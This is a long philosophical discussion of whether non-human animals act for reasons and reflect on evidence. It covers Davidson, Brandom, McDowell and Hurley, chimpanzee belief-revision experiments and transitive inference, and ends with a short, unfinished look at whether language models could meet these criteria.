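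Davidson accepts that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and reflects on them. But he objects that Weiss's description, on which Arthur "believed" in a regularity and "discovered" an exception to it, assumes what it is meant to prove. The objection to the wording is fair, and an invented animal can't show that any real animal reasons without words. But the case does show that, on Davidson's view, nothing Arthur did alone could make him a thinker. Even after years of testing metals, he would still lack beliefs because he had nobody to talk to.

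Davidson and Brandom can both accept that people think without words. Davidson says that someone who has a language can have a thought without having a sentence that expresses it. Infants and animals, which have no language, are harder to account for. Like McDowell, Brandom distinguishes what understanding is from how creatures come to have it. He also thinks there are at least four grades of concept use, each of which requires the ones below it. A creature might only label things, as the parrot does. Describing a thing as red takes more, because other claims follow from a description. Using a claim as part of a larger one takes more still, as when Tom says, "If it rains, the paint will run," without claiming that it will rain.

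Developmental psychologists can look for each of these grades separately, since a child may reach one well before the next. The grades also let Brandom say that an infant acquires sapience gradually. They are less useful for describing animals. A creature that only labels things is still on the parrot's level, and Arthur seems to be well above it, because he expects heat to soften the metal and does something about it when it doesn't.

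Brandom could reply that Arthur has only found out what works. Hammering a metal successfully is different from being right about metals, and the difference may not show until someone disputes what Arthur thinks he has learned. This is Brandom's best reply, and it may well be true of many animals that solve problems by trial and error. It is less convincing about Arthur, who stops trying things, sits still and then does something new. Brandom could instead accept that Arthur reasons because he challenges his own expectations, but then the challenge need not come from another speaker.

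## The view that animals act for reasons by degrees

Weiss's superdog, Arthur, works out for himself how to shape metal, but nothing in the story requires him to reason well about anything else. Susan Hurley thought that many real animals might be like this. McDowell pictures reasons as a single space, in which someone who can find her way around one part can find her way around the rest. Hurley instead pictured islands of reasons in a sea of causes. An animal could act for its own reasons in one area of life and be unable to do so in another. Creatures would then act for reasons in more or fewer areas of life, and more or less flexibly.

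### Reasons bound to one context

Suppose a monkey sees that A dominates B and that B dominates C. She has never seen A and C together, but she infers that A dominates C and makes good use of this in pursuing her various goals. The same monkey might be unable to infer that one tree has more fruit than another from how each compares with a third. Hurley claims only that evolution could have given the monkey the ability to reason this way about rank, where it was most useful, without the ability to transfer it to food.

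The monkey lacks what Hurley calls inferential promiscuity, the ability to take a thought apart and use its parts in reasoning about anything. Hurley thinks philosophers require this ability for having reasons because they start from reasons for belief. If they started from reasons for action, she argues, they would see that a creature can have reasons of its own without this ability, provided it meets two conditions.

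One of them, which she calls *holism*, is that what the animal does must depend on its goals and perceptions together, so that it can try different means to the same end. In experiments, a rat that has learned where food arrives will keep approaching the place even if approaching stops the food from coming, so its approach is not a means of getting food and doesn't meet this condition. But rats press a lever less once pressing no longer brings food.

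Lever pressing is less flexible in another respect. Rats that have learned to associate sugar with nausea immediately approach it less, but they keep pressing the lever for it until they have come across the sugar again. Neither behaviour is simply more flexible than the other. If this is typical, there may be no single scale of rationality on which to rank animals.

Hurley's other condition is that the animal must be able to make mistakes. There has to be a difference between doing the wrong thing for one purpose and doing the right thing for another. A thermostat shows why holism isn't enough, since it responds to both its setting and the temperature. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps the room at 23. Nothing in its workings settles whether it is failing to maintain 20 degrees or succeeding in maintaining 23. We call it faulty because we wanted it to keep the room at 20. Hurley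 thinks that animals can make mistakes because they control their behaviour in more complex ways than a thermostat does, and because their evolutionary history gives their capacities functions that they can fail to perform.

Both conditions can be applied to Sheba, a chimpanzee whom the psychologist Sarah Boysen had taught to use the numerals 1 to 4. Sheba had to point to one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the sweets in that dish, and Sheba got the others. She kept pointing to the fuller dish, and so got fewer sweets. When Boysen put numerals in the dishes instead, Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number, which brought her more sweets. When Boysen went back to using sweets, Sheba went back to pointing to the fuller dish. On Hurley's interpretation, the numerals let Sheba act on a reason she could not use when she was looking at the sweets.

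When choosing between numerals, Sheba seems to meet the holism condition, because her choice depends on which option will bring her more. A stricter test would let her keep whatever she pointed to. If she then switched to the larger number, we could be more confident that she was choosing a means to an end rather than following a rule of picking the smaller number.

The condition about mistakes is harder to apply. If Sheba wants as many sweets as possible, pointing to the fuller dish is a mistake. But perhaps the sight of sweets changes what she is trying to do, and she is just reaching for the bigger pile. Her success with numerals suggests that she wants more sweets, but it doesn't show what she wants when she can see them.

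Or she might know what to do but be unable to stop herself. Hurley doubts this because of the results of a later test, in which Boysen gave five chimpanzees sweets in one dish and a numeral in the other. If self-control were the problem, the sweets should have been especially tempting beside a numeral, yet three of the five did as well as they did with two numerals. The sample is small, and Hurley says her argument doesn't depend on the result. The rival explanation would also fit Hurley's view fairly well, since an animal that knows better but can't stop itself has a reason it fails to act on.

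Hurley admits that she has no conclusive argument that animals can make mistakes in the sense she needs. But she points out that having concepts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a person draws the monkey's inference about rank but not about fruit. She may be misapplying the ordinary rule, or correctly following an odd rule that covers only rank. It is as hard to say what makes one description right for a person as it is for a monkey. This is a fair defence, because her opponents face the same difficulty.

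People seem to have islands of rationality too. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which they should turn over to check that every card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but 90 to 95 per cent choose either D alone or D and 3. People do much better when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and the task is to find cheats. Hurley doesn't conclude that people lack general reasoning abilities, because what they say can show that they have them even when they fail to use them. She thinks language connects our islands.

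### Reasons that come before reflection

The philosopher Fred Dretske set an even lower standard, called minimal rationality. An animal meets it if what it thinks explains what it does, even if its reasons are poor. For example, a bird that got sick from eating one butterfly may refuse a harmless one that looks the same. The bird is mistaken, but it is still acting on what it learned. Niederl (2021) explains in *Practical Animal Reasoning* that Dretske also thought a creature needs a general capacity for rationality before we can criticise it as irrational. Nobody would call a stone irrational for rolling downhill, because it lacks that capacity.

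In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), Alasdair MacIntyre argues that people can reflect on their reasons for acting only if they already have some. A thirsty child, for example, reaches for a cup long before she can ask whether she should. MacIntyre concludes that human reasoning builds on reasons we had before we could speak. He thinks other intelligent animals, such as dolphins, also have reasons of this kind.

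The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock argues similarly that if a creature had to reflect on its reasons before it could have any, there would be an infinite regress. This is a good objection to the view that reflection must come first. It is a weaker objection to the view that having reasons requires only the *ability* to reflect, because a child might acquire reasons and that ability together, just as she learns what buying and selling are together. But this would mean that a thirsty child who cannot yet reflect has no reason to reach for a cup, which is hard to believe.

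Glock also offers a positive argument that some animals act for reasons. As Niederl presents it, an animal acts only if it can respond to the same stimulus in different ways, and only if its beliefs can vary independently of its desires. A leopard frog reportedly snaps at any black spot it sees, whether or not it is hungry, so its snapping doesn't count as an action. A pig that looks for mud only when it wants to wallow does act. It has a goal, and Glock holds that the goal with which an animal acts is a reason for which it acts.

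He adds that reasons are facts, not states of mind. My reason for taking an umbrella is that it is raining, not that I believe it is. So an animal can have a reason without knowing anything about its own beliefs, as long as it is aware of its surroundings.

According to Pfisterer, Rathgeb and Schmidt in *Wittgenstein and Beyond*, Maria Alvarez questions this last step. She thinks we can explain the behaviour Glock describes without supposing that animals are aware of facts. A pig might see the mud, for example, without being aware *that there is mud here*. Glock's account of reasons still requires the pig to grasp a fact, even though it does not require the pig to be aware of its own mental states.

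Keil, in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, objects that the mere fact that it is raining doesn't move anyone to act. Glock himself says that agents act in the light of the facts *as they see them*, and Keil thinks that seeing a fact in this way means treating it as counting in favour of an action. He argues that other animals can't do that because they don't give or accept reasons. On his view, when we judge their behaviour in the light of the facts, we are the ones treating those facts as reasons.

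Keil is right that we could judge a creature's behaviour in this way even if it had no reasons of its own. A gardener can say that a plant did well to grow towards the window. But the pig goes to the mud because of its own perception of the mud and desire to wallow. That puts the pig well above the plant on a scale of acting for reasons, even if it falls short of someone who can say what is good about the mud.

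Keil also points out that Glock is less of a gradualist than he seems. Glock thinks cats and crows behave flexibly enough to count as rational, and that simpler animals do not. So he too draws a line, though a lower one, and faces the same awkward questions about borderline cases as McDowell does.

### Concepts and self-consciousness without speech

Crary argues for continuity between rational agents and other animals on the grounds that some dogs have concepts, in her flexible sense of the word, even though they can't step back and reflect. This sense also lets her answer Davidson, who doubted that a dog could think of a tree in one way and not another. Suppose she and her dog are walking along a street called JFK. She says the dog may believe that they are walking on a street, but not that they are walking on a street named after a president. If so, the dog thinks of the street in some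 ways and not in others.

The example answers only part of Davidson's doubt. It is easy to list thoughts a dog doesn't have, but harder to show that it thinks of the street as a street rather than, say, as the way to the park. Crary therefore needs her detailed observations of how dogs live with people. She thinks these dogs can have partial forms of freedom, and that some may become trustworthy, not merely predictable. McDowell would have to disagree, because he ties freedom to stepping back.

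In *Practically Rational Animals*, Hegarty discusses birds that bend material into hooks. A bird that does this to reach food has to represent a hook that doesn't exist yet and combine that representation with its goal of getting the food. This combination might have evolved, if birds that bent twigs tended to eat better and leave more offspring, or the bird might have copied another. But if the bird thought of the hook for itself, Hegarty argues, it probably represents itself in some way, though without a concept of itself.

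He compares this with the role of the word "I" in explaining human action. In a well-known example, the philosopher John Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. He stops only when he realises that he is that shopper. Believing that *someone* was making a mess had not been enough to make him check his own bag. In the same way, the bird presumably has to represent the hook as something it could make itself.

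Philosophers influenced by Kant tend to hold that rationality requires self-consciousness, which other animals lack. Their empiricist critics reply that animals can be rational without it. Hegarty accepts the Kantian requirement but agrees with the critics that animals can be rational, so he concludes that animals which innovate in this way are probably self-conscious. A Kantian could still object that his standard is too low because it doesn't require a *concept* of oneself. Hegarty's conclusion also depends on whether the bird is innovating. If its species bends twigs in the wild, the behavior may have evolved rather than been invented by the bird.

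### What a defender of McDowell can accept

A defender of McDowell can accept nearly all of this. The monkey responds to rank, the pig to mud and the bird to the usefulness of a hook. In McDowell's terms they all respond to reasons, but nothing so far shows that any of them responds to a reason as such. The bird works out how to get the food without considering whether wanting it is a good enough reason to make the effort.

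Niederl thinks that Glock concedes too much here. He argues that some animals conceive of reasons as reasons by Glock's own standard for having concepts, and he cites research suggesting that animals attribute intentions to others. But a chimpanzee could understand that a rival is trying to get a banana without assessing whether the rival has a good reason to want it, so the research would show only that the chimpanzee understands goals.

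The defender therefore has a sound reply, but must concede that animals may have reasons of their own, make mistakes and perhaps even invent new means to their ends, all without stepping back. Hofmann defends a two-level view of this sort, on which some rational subjects respond to reasons only unreflectively. He concludes that rationality is less unified than his opponents suppose. McDowell's later position also has two levels, but he keeps the word "rational" for the upper one. The remaining dispute is whether the upper level is a single thing.

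### Whether stepping back is one ability

McDowell writes as if the capacity to step back and assess one's reasons were a single ability. But a woman in a field who wonders whether to run from a bull may hold back from running, consider how sure she is that the bull is loose, and weigh the danger against the needs of the child behind her. She could also tell us why she stayed, and defend her decision if we criticised it. Another creature might be able to do only some of these things.

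Animals can monitor their own confidence without doing much else on the list. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, cite rats that opt out of tests too hard for them and macaques that decline memory tests when they can't remember the answer. Melis and Monsó regard such behaviour as unreflective, because an animal can be sensitive to how good its evidence is without thinking about the evidence. People also show this sensitivity when a name feels wrong and they can't say why.

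Weighing evidence is a further ability. Melis and Monsó imagine a gazelle that believes a waterhole is safe until it hears a rustle in the bushes. The rustle simply replaces that belief with its opposite. If two pieces of evidence conflict and are about equally strong, the animal would do better to look again before deciding. Even looking again, they say, need not involve thinking about the evidence itself.

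Melis and Monsó hold that a creature has to think about evidence when something undermines a belief without supporting a rival one, as the date on Ruth's newspaper undermined her belief that it would rain. They argue that to respond to at least some of these undermining defeaters, a creature must identify something as evidence and assess it as misleading. They consider these the two core features of reflection, and they see no reason why either should require words.

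A dog that stops following a man's misleading gestures may just be tired of being disappointed. It would be more plausible that the dog considered the man unreliable if it ignored him the first time he pointed in a new setting, but followed another person's gestures there without hesitation.

Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, suggest looking more widely, for any response to a fact that changes the force of another reason. For example, an animal that can reach food through a transparent tunnel or an opaque one has no reason to prefer either until a competitor is watching. The opacity of one tunnel then becomes a reason to use it. If the animal had learned about tunnels and competitors separately, and chose the opaque tunnel the first time it faced both together, it could not be relying on a habit of doing so.

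This would be impressive, but it might not show, as they hope, that the animal thinks about reasons. Most facts are reasons only in combination with others. Rain is a reason to take an umbrella only if you are going out, and someone who takes one need not have thought about how going out changes the force of the rain as a reason. The animal might similarly put two facts together and see that the opaque tunnel is the better choice. That would be an example of Hurley's holism, but the animal would not clearly be thinking about how one fact changes the force of the other.

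Stating a reason does seem to need language, or something like it. Glock points out that small children answer "why?" with "because", and he takes this to show a partial grasp of what a reason is. But a child can say "because it's mine" well before she can consider whether that is a good reason for refusing to share. And if Melis and Monsó are right, an animal could discount a misleading source without being able to tell anyone why. So the ability to state reasons and the ability to criticise them can each exist without the other.

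An animal might be able to criticize its beliefs but not its desires. For example, it might reject bad evidence about where the food is and never question its desire for food. The woman can doubt that the bull is loose, and she can also decide that her own safety matters less than the child's. McDowell's condition covers both belief and action, but an animal might meet it only for belief.

McDowell could answer that these are fragments of an ability that exists only as a whole. A person who can question one reason can question any other, including the standards by which she judges them, and no collection of separate skills amounts to that ability. This is the best argument for treating stepping back as a single ability. It also explains why a rat that knows when it is guessing would not persuade him, since getting better at detecting its own uncertainty would not bring the rat any closer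 to asking whether it should want the reward.

But this answer also makes the condition harder for people to meet. Most of us question some of our reasons and leave others alone, and the card problem suggests that we don't reason equally well about every subject. McDowell can say that we *could* question any of our reasons, but this seems doubtful for a small child, or for an adult who has never doubted what her elders taught her. If we count such people as able to step back because they can do it in some matters, we should say the same of an animal that can do it only about food. If we instead require the ability to question any reason, there may still be a difference in kind between a reflective adult and a chimpanzee, but some people will fall on the same side as the chimpanzee.

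## What experiments on chimpanzees show about weighing evidence

An animal might be able to question its evidence about where food is without being able to question much else. Melis and Monsó argued that it could show this ability by responding to an undermining defeater, which removes the support for a belief without supporting a rival one. When they wrote, no published study had aimed to test this in animals. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues have since reported experiments on chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025). They concluded that the apes evaluate conflicting evidence "within a reflective process". If they are right, chimpanzees do part of what McDowell thinks only mature human beings can do.

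### Five experiments with hidden food

The experiments all used the same basic task. An experimenter hid food in one of two boxes, gave a chimpanzee a clue about one of them and let it choose. The experimenter then gave it a clue about the other box and let it choose again.

The strongest clue was seeing the food, followed by hearing it rattle and then seeing only traces of it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to Make a Smart Choice*. A rattle was therefore the weaker clue when the ape could see food in the other box, but the stronger clue when the other box had only crumbs beside it.

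In the first two experiments, the researchers varied the order of the clues. The chimpanzees tended to change their choice when the strong clue came second, and to keep it when the strong clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk on this research, reports a sample of 15 chimpanzees and a clear effect of order in both experiments (χ² = 14.03 and χ² = 20.52, each with p < .001). If order made no difference, a result this extreme would occur less than once in a thousand such experiments.

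The third experiment added a box that gave the apes no clue about its contents. An ape saw food in one box and heard a rattle from another, but before it could choose, the experimenter took away the box with the visible food. The apes mostly chose the box that had rattled over the one they knew nothing about, so they had kept track of the weaker clue even while they had a better one.

In the fourth experiment, the apes already had a strong clue that food was in one box and had heard a rattle from the other. The experimenter then either rattled the second box again or let the ape hear another piece of food drop into it. The apes were more likely to switch to the second box after the new sound than after the repeated rattle.

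The fifth experiment tested how 22 chimpanzees responded to defeaters, meaning evidence that undermines earlier evidence. In one version, an ape saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple on it, so the ape could tell that it might have seen only the picture. In the comparison condition, the screen was transparent and gave the ape no reason to doubt what it had seen. In the other version, the ape chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. The apes switched boxes more often after the picture or the stone than after the transparent screen or the leaf (χ² = 16.27, p < .001). The effect did not differ significantly between sight and sound (χ² = 0.11, p = .743).

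These statistics show that the effects are unlikely to be due to chance, but not how large they are. The psychologist Jan Engelmann, the study's senior author, told Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, that the apes followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases and that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern. Krywko writes that the same 20 chimpanzees took part in all five experiments, but 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* gives groups of 15 to 23, which fits the abstract better. Either way, the results do not seem to depend on one or two gifted apes.

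### What a rational ape would do

The researchers compared the apes' choices with a formal model of rational belief revision. To illustrate such a model with invented numbers, suppose that the food is equally likely to be in box A or box B. An ape is twice as likely to get a weak clue pointing to a box if the food is there as if it is in the other box. For a strong clue, it is ten times as likely.

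| What the ape learns | Resulting odds | Probability of the better box | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak clue for A, then strong clue for B | 10 to 2 for B | 0.83 | Switch to B |
| Strong clue for A, then weak clue for B | 10 to 2 for A | 0.83 | Stay with A |
| Strong clue for A, weak clue for B, then a defeater for A's clue | 2 to 1 for B | 0.67 | Switch to B |

In the first case, the probability that the food is in B is 10 divided by 12, or 0.83. In the last case, the defeater cancels the clue for A and leaves only the weak clue for B, so the probability of B is 2 divided by 3, or 0.67. It has risen from 0.17 because A has lost its support, although the ape has learned nothing new in favour of B.

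The model also explains why a repeated rattle should matter less than a new sound. Once the ape knows that something in the box rattles, it learns nothing more from hearing the rattle again. A new and independent weak clue would double the odds for that box, from 2 to 4. If the ape also had a strong clue for the other box, that one would still be the better choice, but its probability would fall from 0.83 to 0.71. An ape that wavers more when the odds are closer would then switch more often, as the chimpanzees did.

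An ape's choices can fit this model even if the ape calculates no probabilities, just as an outfielder can run to the right place without working out where the ball will land. The model describes what a rational ape would choose, but several simpler processes would lead to many of the same choices.

### Simpler explanations

The order experiments rule out the simplest of these. An ape that always followed the latest clue would switch regardless of which clue came first, and a stubborn ape would never switch. But an ape could pass by choosing the box that had given it the stronger signal, without considering what the signal was evidence of. Engelmann told Krywko that he thinks many other animals would pass these tests. In Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, he also said that an animal can revise a belief without really thinking about the evidence.

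The three-box experiment complicates this explanation slightly. The ape has to remember the weaker signal and act on it when the stronger one is no longer available, so it does not simply forget every box except the best one. But it could still be ranking the boxes by how much each signal attracted it.

The repeated rattle was a better test, because if apes simply added up signals, a second rattle should have helped as much as a new sound. Engelmann counts this experiment, along with the one on defeaters, as evidence of a more advanced, reflective rationality. The experiment seems less decisive than he suggests, because animals often lose interest in a repeated sound and pay attention to a new one. And if the new sound was another piece of food dropping into the box, an ape could have preferred that box because it might hold more food, not because it was more likely to hold any.

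The apes' responses to the defeaters are harder to explain by signal strength, because the rattle was just as loud whether the experimenter later revealed a stone or a leaf. If the apes had just learned to avoid boxes containing things they couldn't eat, the leaf should have put them off too, unless they found leaves more appealing than stones. That preference would not explain why they responded in the same way to the picture. The psychologist Cathal O'Madagain, who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that this experiment shows a kind of rationality that the first two do not, because the apes had to keep track of their original information.

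### What the stone tells the ape

In a 2026 reply to the study, Niederl and Virányi argue that the new evidence overrode the apes' earlier evidence and did not merely undermine it. An overriding defeater supports the opposite belief. For example, if Ruth had said that it was raining, the sight of a dry garden would support the belief that it was not.

Whether the stone overrides or undermines the evidence from the rattle depends on what the ape expects to find in the box. If it assumes that there is only one thing inside and learns that the thing is a stone, it can conclude that there is no food there. It can then go to the other box without considering whether the rattle was good evidence. This also explains the leaf result. A leaf doesn't rattle, so something else must have made the noise, and that could still be food.

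The apes' choices can't easily settle this. In the version Krywko describes, a trail of peanuts already led to the other box, so an ape should switch whether it thought the first box was empty or just thought it no longer had a reason to choose that box.

Hofmann, in *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, describes a similar problem in teaching a child. Suppose a parent tells the child to ignore a thermometer when a red light is on. The child might understand that the thermometer is then no guide to the temperature, or she might take the light to mean that the temperature is different from the reading. She would stop believing the reading either way. Hofmann also thinks a creature could in principle be disposed to respond correctly to the light without the concept of a belief, although he finds it hard to see how an ordinary human could acquire that disposition.

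Even if the stone only undermines the ape's evidence, the ape need not be thinking about evidence. The woman in the field might hear a clank and think someone has opened the gate. If she then notices a loose chain swinging against the post, she no longer has a reason to think the gate is open, and she can see this by thinking about the chain, without thinking about her own beliefs. In the same way, an ape may give up its choice because it realises that the stone made the noise.

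Engelmann (2025) himself says that the apes represent the "evidential relation", by which he means the causal connection between evidence and hypothesis. But knowing what caused a noise is different from knowing that the noise was a poor reason for a belief. People often know both because they can move from one thought to the other. The experiment shows that chimpanzees can probably think about what caused the noise, but it doesn't show that they can think about whether the noise was a good reason for a belief. Melis and Monsó based their argument on defeaters that concern the quality of evidence, such as the discovery that a source is unreliable, and the stone may not be one of these.

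The team's claim about reflection is therefore stronger than its results. Hanna Schleihauf, the lead author, told ScienceAlert that reflective responsiveness means being aware of why you hold a belief, and that the apes showed this when they changed their minds. The apes did show that they remembered which clue had led them to a box and understood what might have produced that clue. This takes more than following the strongest signal, but an animal could do it without being aware of why it believes something. The psychologist Christopher Krupenye, an outside expert, agrees that the apes reflect, but he told Scientific American (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*) that he is agnostic about the content of their reflection. They may think mainly in pictures, for example. The content matters because a picture of a stone rattling in a box is not obviously a thought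 about a reason.

### An older dispute about inference

Psychologists have had a similar argument about transitive inference, the kind of reasoning that Hurley's monkey does about rank. *Transitive inference in animals*, by the philosopher Allen, describes how the argument developed. Pigeons learned to choose A over B and B over C, and then chose A over C the first time they saw that pair. They could have done this by relying on past rewards rather than reasoning, since choosing A had always brought a reward and choosing C never had.

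Researchers therefore extended the series to five items and tested B against D. Choosing either had brought a reward half the time, yet rats, pigeons and monkeys reliably chose B. Some researchers called this unambiguous evidence of inference. Others suggested that B had gained value from appearing alongside A, which always brought a reward. To test this, they trained pigeons on just two pairs, A with B and C with D. Choosing A always brought a reward, choosing C did half the time, and choosing B or D never did. The pigeons still preferred B to D, although there was nothing to infer. A simple artificial neural network also learned to make the choices that had seemed to require reasoning.

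A troop of 80 baboons contains 3,160 possible pairs, yet monkeys rapidly learn who outranks whom. Pigeons, by contrast, may need months to learn four pairs of arbitrary symbols. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, could still learn the individual pairs, but unlike other rats, they did not choose B over D. This suggests that healthy rats have two systems, one of which represents the order of the whole series.

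Allen thinks that reasoning and conditioned associations may both be involved, and he asks why an associative explanation should count against a cognitive one. Niederl and Virányi similarly accept that we should prefer neither the simpler nor the more complex explanation unless the evidence favours it. So even though we can explain the chimpanzees' choices without reflection, they may still have reflected. We can't tell from this experiment whether they did, but a better one might settle it.

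### Confidence and unreliable sources

A creature that assesses its evidence should also be able to tell when it doesn't have enough. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The apes were more likely to take the offer if they hadn't seen where the food went. The number of possible hiding places had a similar effect. When the apes learned what was in the other cup, they adjusted their decision accordingly.

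Davidson thought that only a creature with language could understand that it might be mistaken. These apes act as if they might be mistaken, but perhaps an ape that hasn't seen the food just has a weaker expectation of finding it, and so prefers the certain reward. It would then be uncertain without thinking about its uncertainty.

Other studies show apes checking their evidence. In one that Melis and Monsó describe, apes looked into boxes through windows, some of which had lenses that made the food look larger or smaller. If two views of the same box conflicted, the apes were more likely to look in from above before making a final choice. In another, apes double-checked where food was when there was more at stake or when checking was easy. Checking more when the stakes are higher comes close to asking whether a clue is a good enough reason to act, since the same clue may be enough for a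 small reward but not for a large one. But a larger reward might just make an ape more careful, without any judgement about the clue.

Learning that a source is unreliable would be better evidence of reflection, but it is hard to test. In one experiment, dogs followed a person's pointing until he had pointed to some empty containers, and later they tended not to follow him even when he was right. They did tend to follow a new person, but disappointment with the first person could explain this too. Niederl and Virányi think this difficulty is general. An animal usually discovers that a source is unreliable only by being disappointed many times, which they call the Acquisition Problem.

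Niederl and Virányi make the same criticism of a study in which chimpanzees chose between a large grape behind a lens that made it look small and a small grape behind a lens that made it look large. Every chimpanzee learned to choose the grape that was really bigger. Niederl and Virányi think they had learned a simple rule about which grape to avoid. But chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn to pick the smaller-looking of two rewards, as Sheba's trouble with sweets suggests, so the rule may not have been so simple for them.

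In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the problem by changing the signal. They tested 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. One person always indicated the screen that hid a reward, while another was right only half the time. Both people then switched signals, for example from crouching to making a sound. A subject who had concluded that the second person was unreliable should have distrusted that person's new signal as well.

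None of the three groups distinguished between the two people in this way, though all became less willing to follow anyone in later trials. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that human adults do. The two-year-olds' failure suggests that the task is demanding, so the results don't show much about how dogs and pigs differ from us. That difficulty may also explain why the chimpanzees did so well with the stone, where they could see what was wrong with the clue and did not have to infer that someone was a poor guide.

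Engelmann's team has also begun to repeat its experiments with capuchins, baboons, rhesus macaques and young children. Engelmann expects only chimpanzees and perhaps bonobos to pass the harder experiments.

The 2026 abstract includes a social experiment in which 22 chimpanzees each chose a box, with or without evidence, and then watched a competitor choose the other one. The ape could tell whether the competitor had evidence but might not see what it was. Apes changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did (z = 2.02, p = .043). If apes can recognise that another ape is better informed, they do something like what Tom does when he treats Ruth as entitled to her claim about rain. But this effect is much less certain than the others, and the two conditions differ in whether the ape has evidence as well as in whether the competitor does. An ape that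 ignored what the competitor knew would produce the same difference if it simply changed its choice more often when it had no evidence of its own.

### What result would be enough

A better test would distinguish an ape that has lost its reason for choosing a box from one that thinks the box has no food. Suppose an ape hears a rattle from box A and gets no clue about box B. The experimenter then shows it a stone that was in A. If the ape treats the stone only as cancelling the clue, it should go back to giving each box a probability of 0.5. If the experimenter then offered it a smaller but certain reward, as Jones and Call did, it should often accept. An ape that thought A had no food would be confident about B and should refuse.

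This would show that an ape can give up a belief without adopting the opposite one, but the ape could still be thinking only about stones and noises. To show that an animal can judge a source to be unreliable, Niederl and Virányi suggest letting it learn about the source by watching how others respond to it, as people learn from others whom not to trust. The observer would have had no bad experiences with the source itself, but it might merely copy the others. The best evidence would therefore be that it also distrusted a different kind of signal from the same source.

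An ape's first response should be the most informative, because the ape has not yet had a chance to learn a strategy that works without inference. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* describes apes that had to work out whether a partly hidden breadstick was broken. Only one of the 12 showed any sign of inferring this at first. A few more passed after small changes to the procedure, but by then they might have learned a strategy that involved no inference.

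If a chimpanzee passed all these tests in new situations, and also demanded better evidence when more was at stake, we would have good grounds for saying that it responds to some reasons for belief as reasons. It would be holding back from a choice, discounting a bad source and distinguishing a sufficient reason from an insufficient one.

McDowell's defenders could accept this result and keep his account of responding to a reason as such, but they would have to give up the claim that only humans can do it. They could still object that the ape had never questioned its desire for the food. That is true of the experiments so far, in which the apes always had the same goal. Researchers would need to give an ape a reason to doubt the goal itself, and such a test is much harder to devise.

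Engelmann thinks humans have a social kind of rationality that chimpanzees lack, because we can comment on one another's thinking and so improve it. Schleihauf told Scientific American that humans are special because "we give and ask for reasons", which is almost exactly Brandom's phrase. But Brandom thinks a creature needs this practice to reason at all, whereas Schleihauf and Engelmann think it builds on an ability to weigh evidence that chimpanzees also have.

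## Whether an artificial system could meet the criterion

A chimpanzee may be able to weigh evidence even though it cannot tell anyone its reasons. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce reasons fluently whenever someone asks, but it is hard to know whether they weigh any evidence.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous body of human text. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, they then train it on examples of good answers and on human rankings of its responses, so that it can hold a conversation.

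Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether it will rain on her fence this afternoon. It says yes and cites a newspaper's forecast. When she points out that the newspaper is yesterday's, the chatbot agrees and says it has no grounds for predicting rain. Ruth did much the same when Tom corrected her, and no barometer could do it. But perhaps the chatbot has only produced the words people use when they take back a claim.

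### What each view would require

McDowell uses his account of responding to reasons as such to compare people with other animals, and most of his critics make the same comparison. Philosophers have applied Brandom's requirement directly to artificial systems, but the other rows of this table are inferences from what the views imply about people and animals.

| View | Requirement | What would count as meeting it |
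|---|---|---|
| McDowell, on the transcendental reading | The ability to ask whether an apparent reason is good enough | The view states the condition but supplies no test of who meets it |
| Transformative theory | Perception and desire that reason has shaped | Senses and goals of the machine's own that depend on its ability to reflect |
| Davidson | Beliefs, and an understanding that they can be mistaken | Communicating with others about objects to which they and the machine both respond |
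| Brandom | Commitments that others can hold it to | Defending its claims, accepting what follows from them and taking them back when it loses its entitlement |
| Gradualism | Several abilities, any of which may be present without the others | Evidence about each ability, in each area where the machine might use it |

McDowell's condition does not require a biological body. If a machine could ask whether an apparent reason was good enough, it would respond to reasons as such. We can find out only through research whether any machine does.

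In his reply to Macdonald, however, McDowell supposes that free acts do not fall under natural law. A computer's output follows from its input by calculation, apart from any random numbers its designers have added, so it seems that no computer could be free in this sense. McDowell does not draw this conclusion himself. It would exclude a machine because of how its parts work, no matter how well the machine questioned its reasons, and it depends on a claim about freedom that he has done little to defend.

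Fazi (2025), in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, applies Kant more directly to these systems. She argues that they combine their material into a unified whole, somewhat as Kant thought the mind combines what the senses deliver, but that the unity is "that of a structure, not a self". On her view, a model creates its own internal representational reality. Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses Davidson to question whether it makes sense to credit models with worlds detached from the one people share. Even if Fazi is right, the unity she describes would probably not satisfy McDowell, who thinks the unity of experience belongs to a thinker who can make judgements about it.

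### From recommendations to conversations

In *Aliens in the Space of Reasons?*, Heinrichs and Knell (2021) asked whether artificial systems had already entered the space of reasons. Their examples included Amazon's recommendations, voice assistants such as Siri, a program that taught itself the board game Go, and a network that classified skin lesions about as well as 21 dermatologists. People already treat the outputs of such systems as premises. If you ask a friend how she knows she will like a book, "Amazon recommended it to me" is an ordinary answer.

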